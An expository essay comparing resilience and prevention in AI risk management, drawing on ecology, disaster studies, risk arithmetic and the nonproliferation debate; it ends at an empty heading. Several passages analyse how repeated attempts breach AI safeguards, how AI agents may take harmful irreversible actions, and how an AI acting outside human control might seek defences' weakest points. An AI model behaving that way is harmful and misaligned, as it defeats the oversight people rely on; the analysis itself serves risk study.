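# Resilience and Prevention in AI Risk Management

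## Two approaches to risk and what each assumes

AI risk management means identifying the harm that artificial intelligence could do and keeping it within bounds. Governments, AI companies and researchers take two broad approaches. Prevention, or security as prevention, means using barriers, restrictions, safeguards or deterrence to keep a harmful event from happening. For example, a company may train its model to refuse help with a cyberattack, or a government may restrict who can buy the chips on which large models run. Resilience is the ability of a system or society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks while keeping its essential functions. Examples include a hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down and a country that has stockpiled vaccines and rehearsed distributing them.

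Resilience and prevention are both older than the debate about AI, and both rely on assumptions from forestry, drug regulation and disaster relief. Some of those assumptions apply well to AI, but others do not, most importantly the assumption that whatever causes the damage does not intend it.

### A new approach and a property of the whole system

The word "emergent" fits resilience in a historical sense, because resilience is a newly rising approach to risk. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, called it a fashionable buzzword and explained the fashion by a run of threats that governments could neither foresee nor stop. In the United States, they write, prevention had traditionally justified a top-down approach to disaster: governments drew up inspection regimes for known risks and lists of tasks for each level of government. The attacks of September 11, 2001 strengthened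 that habit. Then Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Experts had predicted the disaster, and the city still had little to fall back on once the levees failed. (Political critics distrust a word malleable enough to cover finance, defence and city planning at once.)

AI researchers later adopted the idea and are still extending it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), by Gandhi and colleagues, measures how ready a society is for advanced AI using three capacities from disaster research: coping with a shock in the short term, adjusting to future ones, and transforming institutions outright. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) applies the same scheme to AI companies and to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

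"Emergent" also has a meaning from systems theory, where an emergent property belongs to a whole system but to none of its parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but air travel had still not recovered, because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work and flights continued to run late. Resilience to AI risks is emergent in the same way. An evaluator can test whether one model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody can determine a country's resilience by inspecting a single model, hospital or power company, because it depends on how they all behave together when one of them fails.

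### From forests to technology policy

Resilience got its technical meaning from ecology, where Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that his colleagues had treated as one. Holling defines stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with a faster return meaning greater stability. He defines resilience as a measure of persistence, based on how much change a system can absorb while the relationships among its populations stay the same.

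Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in eastern Canada. Six outbreaks have occurred since the early 1700s, and between them the budworm is extremely rare. When a run of dry years coincides with stands of mature fir, the insect multiplies faster than its predators and parasites can respond. It then kills so many trees that its own numbers collapse. The outbreak favours spruce and birch, which the fir had been crowding out, and young fir grows back among them. The forest is very unstable but has persisted for centuries, which Holling attributes to these fluctuations.

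Holling pictured the general case as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The state of the system moves like a ball that spirals back toward the bottom, unless a wide swing carries it out through the gap, after which some population dies out. Resilience can be measured by the area from which the ball always returns, which he called the domain of attraction, and by the height of the gap above the bottom, which shows how much conditions have to change before every path leads to extinction. Neither can be inferred from how steady the system is from day to day. Fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods until the populations suddenly crashed, and none showed signs of recovering when the fishing eased. Holling concluded that managers who aim at a constant yield may shrink the domain of attraction without noticing, so that a rare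 event the system could once absorb now pushes it out of that domain. Managers who aim at resilience need a system that can absorb unexpected events of any kind, but they do not need to forecast those events precisely.

Holling's measure of resilience does not fully transfer from forests to societies. A budworm outbreak destroys most of the mature fir, but Holling still counts the forest as resilient because the relationships persist. A government that applied his measure to its citizens could lose a great many of them and still call the society resilient. Most definitions for social use therefore require essential functions to survive, and the one by Boin and colleagues requires core institutions to survive.

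Writers on infrastructure soon borrowed the idea. Lindseth recounts in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* that Amory and L. Hunter Lovins credited Holling when they called for a "design science of resilience" in *Brittle Power*. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky established the idea in the social sciences with *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he contrasted it with anticipation, his word for prevention. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he describes anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage, as when a regulator forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. An industry able to create new drugs for new diseases is resilient. Part of his argument is that a regulator who forbids too much also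 weakens the industry that would have to respond to the next disease.

Wildavsky argued that resilience is the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how to stop it and how much effort that takes, and then act on that knowledge. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, says that anticipation requires knowing the kind of harm, its probability, and a remedy that does not make matters worse. It calls these requirements "large, often impossibly so". Resilience also requires big reserves of things that are useful against almost anything, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and working organisations. Wildavsky wanted a mixture of the two but leaned toward resilience when in doubt.

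The rule considers how much people know but not the size of the worst loss. People can learn from an error only if some of them survive it. Wildavsky had already recognised this in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), which said that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. That qualification matters more for AI than for most of the consumer hazards in the book. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, used AI as one of three test cases and suggested that lowering the probability of such a threat may do more good than raising resilience to it. Baum also points out that neither kind of analysis works for a threat about which people know literally nothing, so ignorance alone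 is not a reason to prefer resilience. Usually people know something. The Venetians of the Black Death had never heard of bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease.

The study of accidents produced a further strand, resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and a dozen other safety researchers founded at a symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. They and their successors study aviation, anaesthesia, power plants and similar work, where skilled people keep dangerous systems running under time pressure and with conflicting goals. Hollnagel says a resilient organisation needs the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. Woods distinguishes resilience from robustness. A robust system copes with the challenges its designers foresaw, while a resilient one can adapt to a surprise for which it has no ready answer, and can keep doing so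 for years. On this view, extra controls sometimes reduce safety because they take away the operators' room to improvise. Hollnagel also makes anticipation a part of resilience, whereas Wildavsky opposed the two. The organisation looks ahead to keep its reserves adequate, without claiming to know which event is coming.

In *Resilience*, the law scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) applied the concept to emerging technologies, including AI. They classify governance tools by whether they work before or after harm occurs, and by whether they permit a technology by default or restrict it. Risk analysis comes before the harm and is permissive. For example, a regulator estimates the toxicity of a new chemical and reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Precaution also comes before the harm, but it restricts an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Their example is the genetic modification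 of flu viruses. Liability comes after the harm, as when courts compensate the victims of a self-driving car. Marchant and Stevens class it as prohibitive, which is debatable because a liability rule forbids nothing and only charges for damage. Resilience also comes after the harm, but it is permissive. People have to prepare for it in advance, with monitoring, redundant systems, stockpiles or "kill switches" that disable a technology, but these preparations take effect only once something has gone wrong.

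Marchant and Stevens chose artificial intelligence as their example of a risk suited to resilience. They judged the danger of a superintelligent system too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits of AI, and recommended early detection and kill switches. Their description of the danger is now dated. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Marchant and Stevens also write that the case for precaution is much stronger where a risk is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the modified flu virus under precaution. An AI model that can help a novice modify a flu virus therefore calls for both resilience and precaution.

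### The assumptions side by side

These traditions make different bets about the world. The table sets them out for planners who put most of their weight on one approach.

| Question | Planners who rely on prevention | Planners who rely on resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Can people foresee the threat? | Yes, well enough to name it, judge its likelihood and choose a remedy | Only in part, so general reserves matter more than plans for one event |
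| Is the adversary intelligent, and does it adapt? | If so, barriers have to cover every route it can find, or punishment has to deter it | If so, some attacks will succeed, and defenders have to learn as fast as attackers do |
| Is failure avoidable? | Yes, at a cost worth paying | No, some failures will happen whatever anyone does |
| Is recovery possible? | Perhaps not, which is the reason to stop the event | Yes, essential functions survive or people can restore them in time |
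| Where does control sit? | With a few bodies near the source: governments, regulators, AI developers | With many bodies near the damage: hospitals, firms, local authorities, households |
| What counts as success? | The event does not happen | The disruption is small and short, and the next one does less damage |

The borrowed ideas fit AI worst in the row on adversaries. A person who attacks with the help of AI may study the defences and look for the weakest point, as a budworm or a hurricane cannot, and an AI system acting outside human control might do the same. A barrier with one gap can give very little protection against such an opponent, who will go to the gap, and punishment deters only those whom a state can find. Recovery is also harder, because an attacker can strike again during repairs or destroy the backups first. Bengio and colleagues include offline backups, kept in storage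 with no network connection, among their recovery measures, and these guard against the destruction of backups. Woods uses the term decompensation for a common pattern of collapse in which a system copes with repeated blows and looks healthy until it has used up its capacity to cope, then fails all at once.

Success is hard to judge under both approaches. With prevention, a year without an attack may mean that the barrier held or that nobody tried to get past it. With resilience, people can observe the damage and time the recovery, but they disagree about what a good recovery is. Boin and colleagues ask whether a system has to return to its former state, merely function again, or come out stronger than before, and they suggest that the answer should depend on how severe the disturbance was. Restoring key functions quickly would be impressive after a catastrophe, while one should expect improvement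 after a routine disturbance.

### Where a measure acts on the path to harm

To classify a measure such as a spam filter or a prison sentence, a planner needs more than general assumptions, and it helps to trace one harm from its source. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides this path into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message written for one particular person.

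A developer builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing messages (development), and the model becomes available to many people (diffusion). A criminal uses it to mass-produce spear-phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into sensitive files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

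Measures can break this chain at every link. Bernardi and colleagues call those that act before development or diffusion "capability-modifying interventions". These change what AI systems can do or who can use them. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse requests for phishing messages, release it in stages, or offer it only through an online service where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off offenders.

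The remaining measures are forms of adaptation, which means changing society to reduce the harm while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Avoidance measures make the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and the state can threaten phishers with prison, which counts as avoidance because the threat deters them before the crime, even though the sentence comes after it. Defensive measures keep the messages from succeeding once they have been sent. They include training for staff, software that flags suspicious mail, and a rule that only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedial measures limit the harm after the files have been stolen. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones. The government might make it less tempting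 for engineers to work for the foreign state, since stolen plans are of limited use without people who know how to carry them out.

Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation alongside work on the models themselves. They compare this to climate policy, in which countries both cut emissions and build flood defences, and argue that people who worry about the most advanced AI have neglected adaptation. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt. A resilient society can repeatedly assess new risks, evaluate possible responses, adopt the good ones and measure whether they work.

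Adaptation can be prevention as well as recovery, so the two approaches do not divide neatly into measures taken before and after an event. Keeping staff names private and filtering suspicious mail are both adaptation, and unlike capability-modifying measures they leave the attacker's capabilities unchanged, but both aim to prevent the break-in. Only remedial measures take effect after the break-in, and even these can count as prevention, depending on which event one has in mind. For the manufacturer, the event is the theft, and decoy documents are a way of coping with it. For the ministry of defence, the event is a working copy of the weapon in foreign hands, and the same decoys help to prevent it. Bernardi and colleagues advise anyone using their chain to choose a particular use, harm or impact first and identify the other steps from there. The same advice applies to the word "prevention",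 which means little until the event is specified.

### Four functions and a blurred border

Bengio and colleagues sort measures by function instead. Resistance measures reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal functions afterwards, and adaptation transforms systems to make them less vulnerable to future shocks. (Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" more broadly, to cover everything after diffusion.) For example, a firm might resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. It might absorb an attack by dividing its network into segments and isolating the infected ones while backup equipment carries the essential work. It might then recover by rebuilding its machines from offline copies without paying a ransom, and adapt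 by reporting the incident to a body that passes the lesson on to others.

The login check and DNA synthesis screening are both prevention by any ordinary standard. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous genetic sequences before producing them. Bengio and colleagues list it as a resistance measure against biological attack. They acknowledge that the four categories often overlap, and their definition of resilience varies within the same report. The chapter on resilience defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover and adapt, while the glossary leaves out "resist". Disaster researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. Boin and colleagues describe a scale that runs from preventing something bad, through keeping it from getting worse, to recovering once it has happened. They chose a wide definition of resilience that covers the whole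 scale, rather than a strict one that covers only the recovery end.

The wide definition of resilience includes prevention, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is better. A comparison has to look at what each measure does, above all whether it lowers the chance of an event or the damage once the event has happened. DNA screening lowers the chance of an event, while a stockpile of vaccines lowers the damage. Bengio and colleagues' report lists both in the same row of a table, but a government with money for only one still has to choose between them.

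## How preventing harm and recovering from it trade off

To choose between DNA screening and a vaccine stockpile, a government needs a common unit for what each would achieve. Risk analysts often use expected loss, which is the damage an event would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. A simple version has three quantities. P is the chance of the event in a given period, L is the loss it would cause if nobody could repair anything, and r is the share of that loss that recovery removes. The expected loss is then

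P × L × (1 − r)

Suppose a firm faces a 10% chance this year of a cyberattack that would cost $100,000, and it could recover 20% of that. Its expected loss is 0.10 × $100,000 × 0.80, or $8,000. A better barrier that cuts the chance of an attack to 5% would reduce the expected loss to $4,000. So would better backups that raise the recovered share to 60%, because the unrecovered share would fall from 80% to 40%. If the firm cares only about expected loss, it should buy whichever is cheaper.

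Economists have studied this choice since Ehrlich and Becker (1972) named the two kinds of spending in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does. Self-insurance lowers the size of the loss, as when a farmer stores water against a drought. Market insurance only passes the loss to someone else. A hospital with a good policy may get its money back after a ransomware attack, but its patients have still missed their operations. For society as a whole, r should therefore count only the damage that people avoid or undo. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, extended the two ideas to countries, which have few outside insurers.

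Because the quantities multiply, success with one approach reduces the value of the other. At a 10% chance of attack, raising r by ten percentage points lowers the firm's expected loss by 1. If a barrier has already halved that chance to 5%, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.5.

Although the average losses are equal, the backups also limit the worst loss. With the barrier, the firm has a 5% chance of losing 80, and with the backups it has a 10% chance of losing 40. A cautious owner who could not survive a loss of 80 would prefer the backups, even at a somewhat higher price. The barrier does not reduce the loss when an attack gets through, so the worst outcome is still a loss of 80, plus the cost of the barrier.

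### Losses beyond recovery

The backups look much worse if some attacks leave nothing to restore. Suppose the 10% chance that remains after the firm's present efforts is really a 9.9% chance of losing 100 and a 0.1% chance of irrecoverably losing 100,000. The common attack adds 9.9 to the expected loss and the rare one adds 100. A barrier that halves both chances cuts the expected loss by 54.95. A recovery programme that halves the loss from the common attack cuts it by 4.95, and even a perfect one would cut it by only 9.9.

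Experience could easily mislead the firm about this. Because 99% of attacks are recoverable, there is about an 82% chance that the first twenty will all be. After twenty such attacks, the recovery team would have an excellent record, and the case for spending more on it would look strong.

The share of disasters from which people recover is a poor guide for another reason, which is that better prevention can lower it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that, for civilisation as a whole, if prevention mainly stops the more recoverable catastrophes, the remaining ones look harder to survive even while the total risk of extinction or permanent collapse falls. In the firm's case, a barrier that stopped nine in ten of the common attacks and half of the rare ones would make the firm much safer but lower the recoverable share from 99% to about 95%.

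Economists met a similar difficulty with irreplaceable possessions. Cook and Graham noted that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can value, and that no comparable theory existed for goods that cannot be replaced. For example, insurance can pay the owner of a burnt family portrait but cannot replace it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, give the most formal version of this point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adapts the formula that banks use for bad loans to AI agents that handle customers' money. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when an action is irreversible, such as a transfer to an outside account that nobody can call back, no amount of review or repair can substitute for making it impossible. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the transfer. But many banks could hold large transfers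 until a person approves them, and in one of the paper's own simulations reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. An irreversible action can therefore still be stopped if there is a pause before it. Whether there would be such a pause before people lost control of AI, perhaps permanently, is a separate question.

### Repeated attempts

So far we have treated each event as a single trial, but attackers can try again. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the chance that at least one gets through is above 99.99%. In general, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance that the barrier fails on one attempt and T is the number of attempts. To keep the chance of any breach to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the barrier would have to stop about 99.999% of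 them.

Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula for an agent that takes many steps before anyone checks its work. With their illustrative numbers, the agent has a 0.4% chance of a harmful financial action at each step, which comes to 4.7% over 12 steps. Under attack the chance per step rises to 18%, and over 12 steps it comes to 91%. (They write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

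The effect of repeated attempts depends on how much damage one breach does. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts lets through an average of ten in 1,000. If each breach exposes one password, improving the barrier to 99.5% halves the loss. If one breach is enough for a disaster, the same improvement only lowers the chance of disaster from nearly 100% to 99.3%. Repeated attempts therefore make prevention least effective where recovery cannot help either. The remaining options are to make the barrier far better or to reduce the number of attempts, for instance by deterring attackers or keeping dangerous tools from them.

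Real attempts are rarely independent. A thousand attackers who all use the same failed trick have in effect made one attempt. But once one attacker finds a trick that works, the rest can copy it, and the barrier may stop nobody until the defenders learn of the gap and close it.

### Layers that fail together

Most defences have more than one layer, and one can extend the arithmetic to cover them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. Prevention fails with probability c, and a catastrophe begins. The response then fails to keep it from becoming global with probability g, and humanity then fails to survive it with probability e. The chance of extinction is

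p = c × g × e

They reserve the word "resilience" for the third stage, although the response also belongs to resilience in the wider sense.

Since the three factors multiply, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors advise planners to ask which one they can halve the most times, rather than which they can cut by the most percentage points. Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%, so that p is 0.1%. Cutting g by ten points, to 40%, removes a fifth of the risk, while cutting e by half a point, to 0.5%, removes half of it. A factor close to 100% is often the hardest to halve. In their example of a large asteroid, people might deflect it or store food for the years of darkness afterwards, but they could do little after it struck to keep the catastrophe from becoming global, so money for that stage would be better spent on the other two.

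When every stage has a fair chance of stopping a threat, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend splitting a large budget among all three, because the cheap improvements in any one stage soon run out. A small budget may be spent before then, in which case it should all go to the best single stage. They leave out the effects one stage can have on another, which can be large. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic slow the disease but may also slow research into a treatment.

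The probabilities in the formula are conditional, so g is the chance that the response fails given that prevention has already failed. People often multiply the layers' ordinary failure rates instead. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how large the resulting error can be. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for preventing AI systems from doing harm against seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. The comparison was theoretical, so it does not show how strong the overlap is, but it supports their advice that a fairly unreliable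 technique can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

The same attack can defeat both prevention and recovery. An intruder skilled enough to get past the firm's barrier may also be skilled enough to delete its backups, so r is lowest when the barrier has failed. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attacker strikes in 3% of customer sessions. During an attack, harmful actions become more likely, the recoverable share falls from 85% to 25%, and damage spreads two and a half times as far. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. Attacks occur in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. These figures are invented for illustration, but any planner who multiplies P from one study by r from another risks the same kind of error.

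### Harm that spreads faster than people respond

Recovery takes time, so r, the chance of recovery, depends on how fast the damage grows. Nagaraj and Lee treat r as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If a bank detects 80% of bad transfers in time and can reverse half of those, it recovers 40%. Faster reversals would not help with transfers the bank never detects.

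For harm that spreads faster as it grows, such as an epidemic or a computer worm, a twofold change in speed can make the difference between almost full recovery and none. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every day would infect all 1,024 machines in a network after ten days. A team that needs five days to stop it finds 32 machines infected and saves 97% of the network. If the worm doubles every twelve hours instead, all the machines are infected by the time the same team can stop it.

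Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should detect damage early, keep a response ready to start at once, and avoid storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. They add that slowing the spread helps a great deal if something else can eventually stop it. In their view, what counts as fast depends on how quickly the defenders can respond, and they may get faster too. In the example, a barrier between the two halves of the network that held the worm back for two days might help more than a bigger repair team, because it would give recovery efforts time to work even though it would not prevent the initial infection.

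### How protection changes behaviour

People tend to take more risks when they are protected, which economists and safety researchers call risk compensation. A firm with excellent backups may put off updating its software, or connect machines it once kept apart. If raising r to 60% led the firm to take risks that doubled P to 20%, its expected loss would again be 0.20 × 100 × 0.40 = 8. Prevention can have the same effect. A company that trusts the safeguards on its AI model may release the model more widely, which raises the loss if the safeguards fail.

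A firm that takes extra risk usually gains something from it, such as faster service or lower costs, so it may still be better off. The problem is worse when other people bear the loss. An AI developer that expects hospitals and governments to deal with the damage from an incident has less reason to prevent one, and funding for recovery could strengthen that expectation.

Insurance is the classic case of this trade-off, but Ehrlich and Becker showed that it need not make people careless. If an insurer can observe how much a customer spends on protection and lowers the premium to match, insurance can lead the customer to spend more on protection. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* applies this idea to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Each AI developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on an independent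 score of its safety practices. The incentive would depend on the score's accuracy, which is hard to check because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

### Whether anyone can estimate the numbers for AI

All these calculations need values for P, L and r, and critics deny that anyone has them for the gravest AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine how a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have no past cases of anything close to extinction by AI to count, as car insurers count accidents. They also have no theory of how companies and governments will develop AI, whereas astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from physics and thousands of small impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting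 tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among forecasting specialists.

A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates rare events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the forecaster without this limit is better. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1% could therefore have an excellent reputation, and governments that multiplied that 1% by billions of lives would reach drastic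 conclusions.

Later estimates of the probability of catastrophe are no closer together. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes a 75% probability from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs its model at 25%, 10% and 5%, based on other forecasts and surveys. Part of the gap exists because the model assumes that AI development goes ahead at full speed, while the lower figures aren't based on that assumption. Scaling the probability changes the level of risk in the model but not the relative effects of the policies.

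In P × L × (1 − r), likewise, halving P and halving the unrecovered share are worth the same whether P is 10% or 0.01%. A government needs to know P to decide how much to spend in total, but it can often choose between two measures against the same event without knowing P. To make that choice, it does need some idea of how the probability divides between recoverable and irrecoverable losses. When the firm's chance of losing 100,000 was 0.1%, the barrier saved eleven times as much as the recovery programme. If that chance were 0.001%, the barrier would save 5.45 and the programme 4.95, so the cheaper one would probably be better value.

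Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that depend on such probability estimates, and should prefer policies that help across a wide range of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the consequences of each policy are as uncertain as the probabilities, and that it is sometimes unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They recommend resilience as the overall approach. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) similarly advise policymakers to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread and keep the capacity to adapt. All of them come close to Wildavsky's preference for resilience when in doubt.

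But a planner who relies on recovery also estimates that r is well above zero for the events that matter most, and nobody can check that estimate against past cases either. Not knowing P does not make it low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can accept this principle and still think that an irrecoverable loss justifies a lower standard of proof.

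Others reply that people can price severe, unprecedented losses because insurers already do. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, describe the United States terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected information from insurers in a yearly "data call". Since at least 2020 it has also given them a detailed scenario of a new, imaginary attack each year and asked them to estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% of the relevant firms respond. The estimated losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government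 between $4 million and $7 million a year.

Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI. They argue that insurers already know how to price the kinds of damage a biological weapon or a large cyberattack would do, whether or not AI was involved. They concede that an AI disaster could be global and could set off other disasters, which would require the method to cover far more than a single attack in Virginia.

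The exercise answers only part of the objection, because it produces figures for losses but hardly any for probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, noted this limit and proposed that underwriters estimate both losses and probabilities. One team would keep inventing detailed new disasters, so that fewer events would come as a complete surprise, and another would independently assign each a probability and a cost. An underwriter's probability for an unprecedented disaster would still be a judgement, but a disciplined one whose reasons others could examine. The data call also largely leaves out recovery. The 2026 scenario assumes that the cloud service returns within a week, so insurers do not have to estimate how long repairs would take. If the Treasury had them price the same attack with outages of a day, a week and a month, the differences would show the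 value of faster recovery.

Insurers are less confident about AI than this proposal might suggest. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's database of safety reports.

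For harms that already occur often, analysts can estimate P more systematically. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts estimate each factor first for attackers who use little or no AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. They give ranges instead of single figures, and a computer simulation combines these into a result such as the chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Separating the factors also makes it easier to compare measures, since deterrence lowers the number of attackers, safeguards lower their success rate and backups lower the damage. Murray and colleagues have tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that data on harm from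 AI are too scarce to check the results well. For an event that has never happened in any form, experts would have no earlier rate to start from.

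## Limiting who can get dangerous AI capabilities

Nonproliferation policy aims to reduce the number of attacks by limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Examples are export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter them. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to reject nonproliferation and rely on resilience. Few people have so directly proposed replacing one approach with the other, and events since then have tested several of the essay's premises.

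### The case for restriction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for restriction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep certain capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect to keep those capabilities from China or any other superpower, which they would restrain mainly through the mutual threat of sabotage. They argue that protecting model weights from a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Protecting the weights from terrorists and disloyal employees is easier.

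Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict AI chips, model weights and access to finished models. They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence listing the chips, the buyer and any later transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also determine which country it was in by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it had been smuggled. Companies would guard their weights more closely, and governments would agree to prohibit the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist. Developers who offer models online would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that real virologists could still get help. Hendrycks and colleagues would also presume a developer partly liable if someone used its model to cause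 great harm. They prefer this to licensing AI developers, because most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up with good practice.

They base these limits on the offence-defence balance, which means whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the restricted class. A new pathogen can spread while researchers are still looking for a cure. The Chrome browser gets frequent updates, but the operators of a power grid or a waterworks may leave a flaw open for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop running or the firm that wrote the software has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one such flaw, so the defenders have to find them all. Nobody can take back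 a model's weights after they have been published.

### Four premises against it

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no such regime could last. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, since many organisations publish their code, data and training methods in full. States and rich companies can easily afford to train even the best models, so restriction would require unprecedented cooperation between countries.

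The cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, so enforcement has to become harsher. Because criminals can ignore a licence requirement, inspectors have to watch the places where models are trained. They can do this while training requires a huge data centre, but once a small firm can train an equally able model in an ordinary server room, they would have to watch those rooms too.

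The remaining premise is that restriction creates single points of failure. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce is also vulnerable if someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own model. Safety research suffers too, because only those companies' employees have the deep access it needs.

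Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences at the points where attackers use AI. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a phisher, and the model has no way to distinguish them, but a mail filter can catch the phishing message whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems first. Google, for example, has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restricting access to AI deprives defenders of a useful tool, while determined attackers can still build their own.

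They also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons, and prefer to compare AI accidents with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the effects of an accident would be felt locally. This is a fair point about accidents, and they do not extend it to misuse. Someone who downloads a model in one country can use it to attack another.

### What would replace restriction

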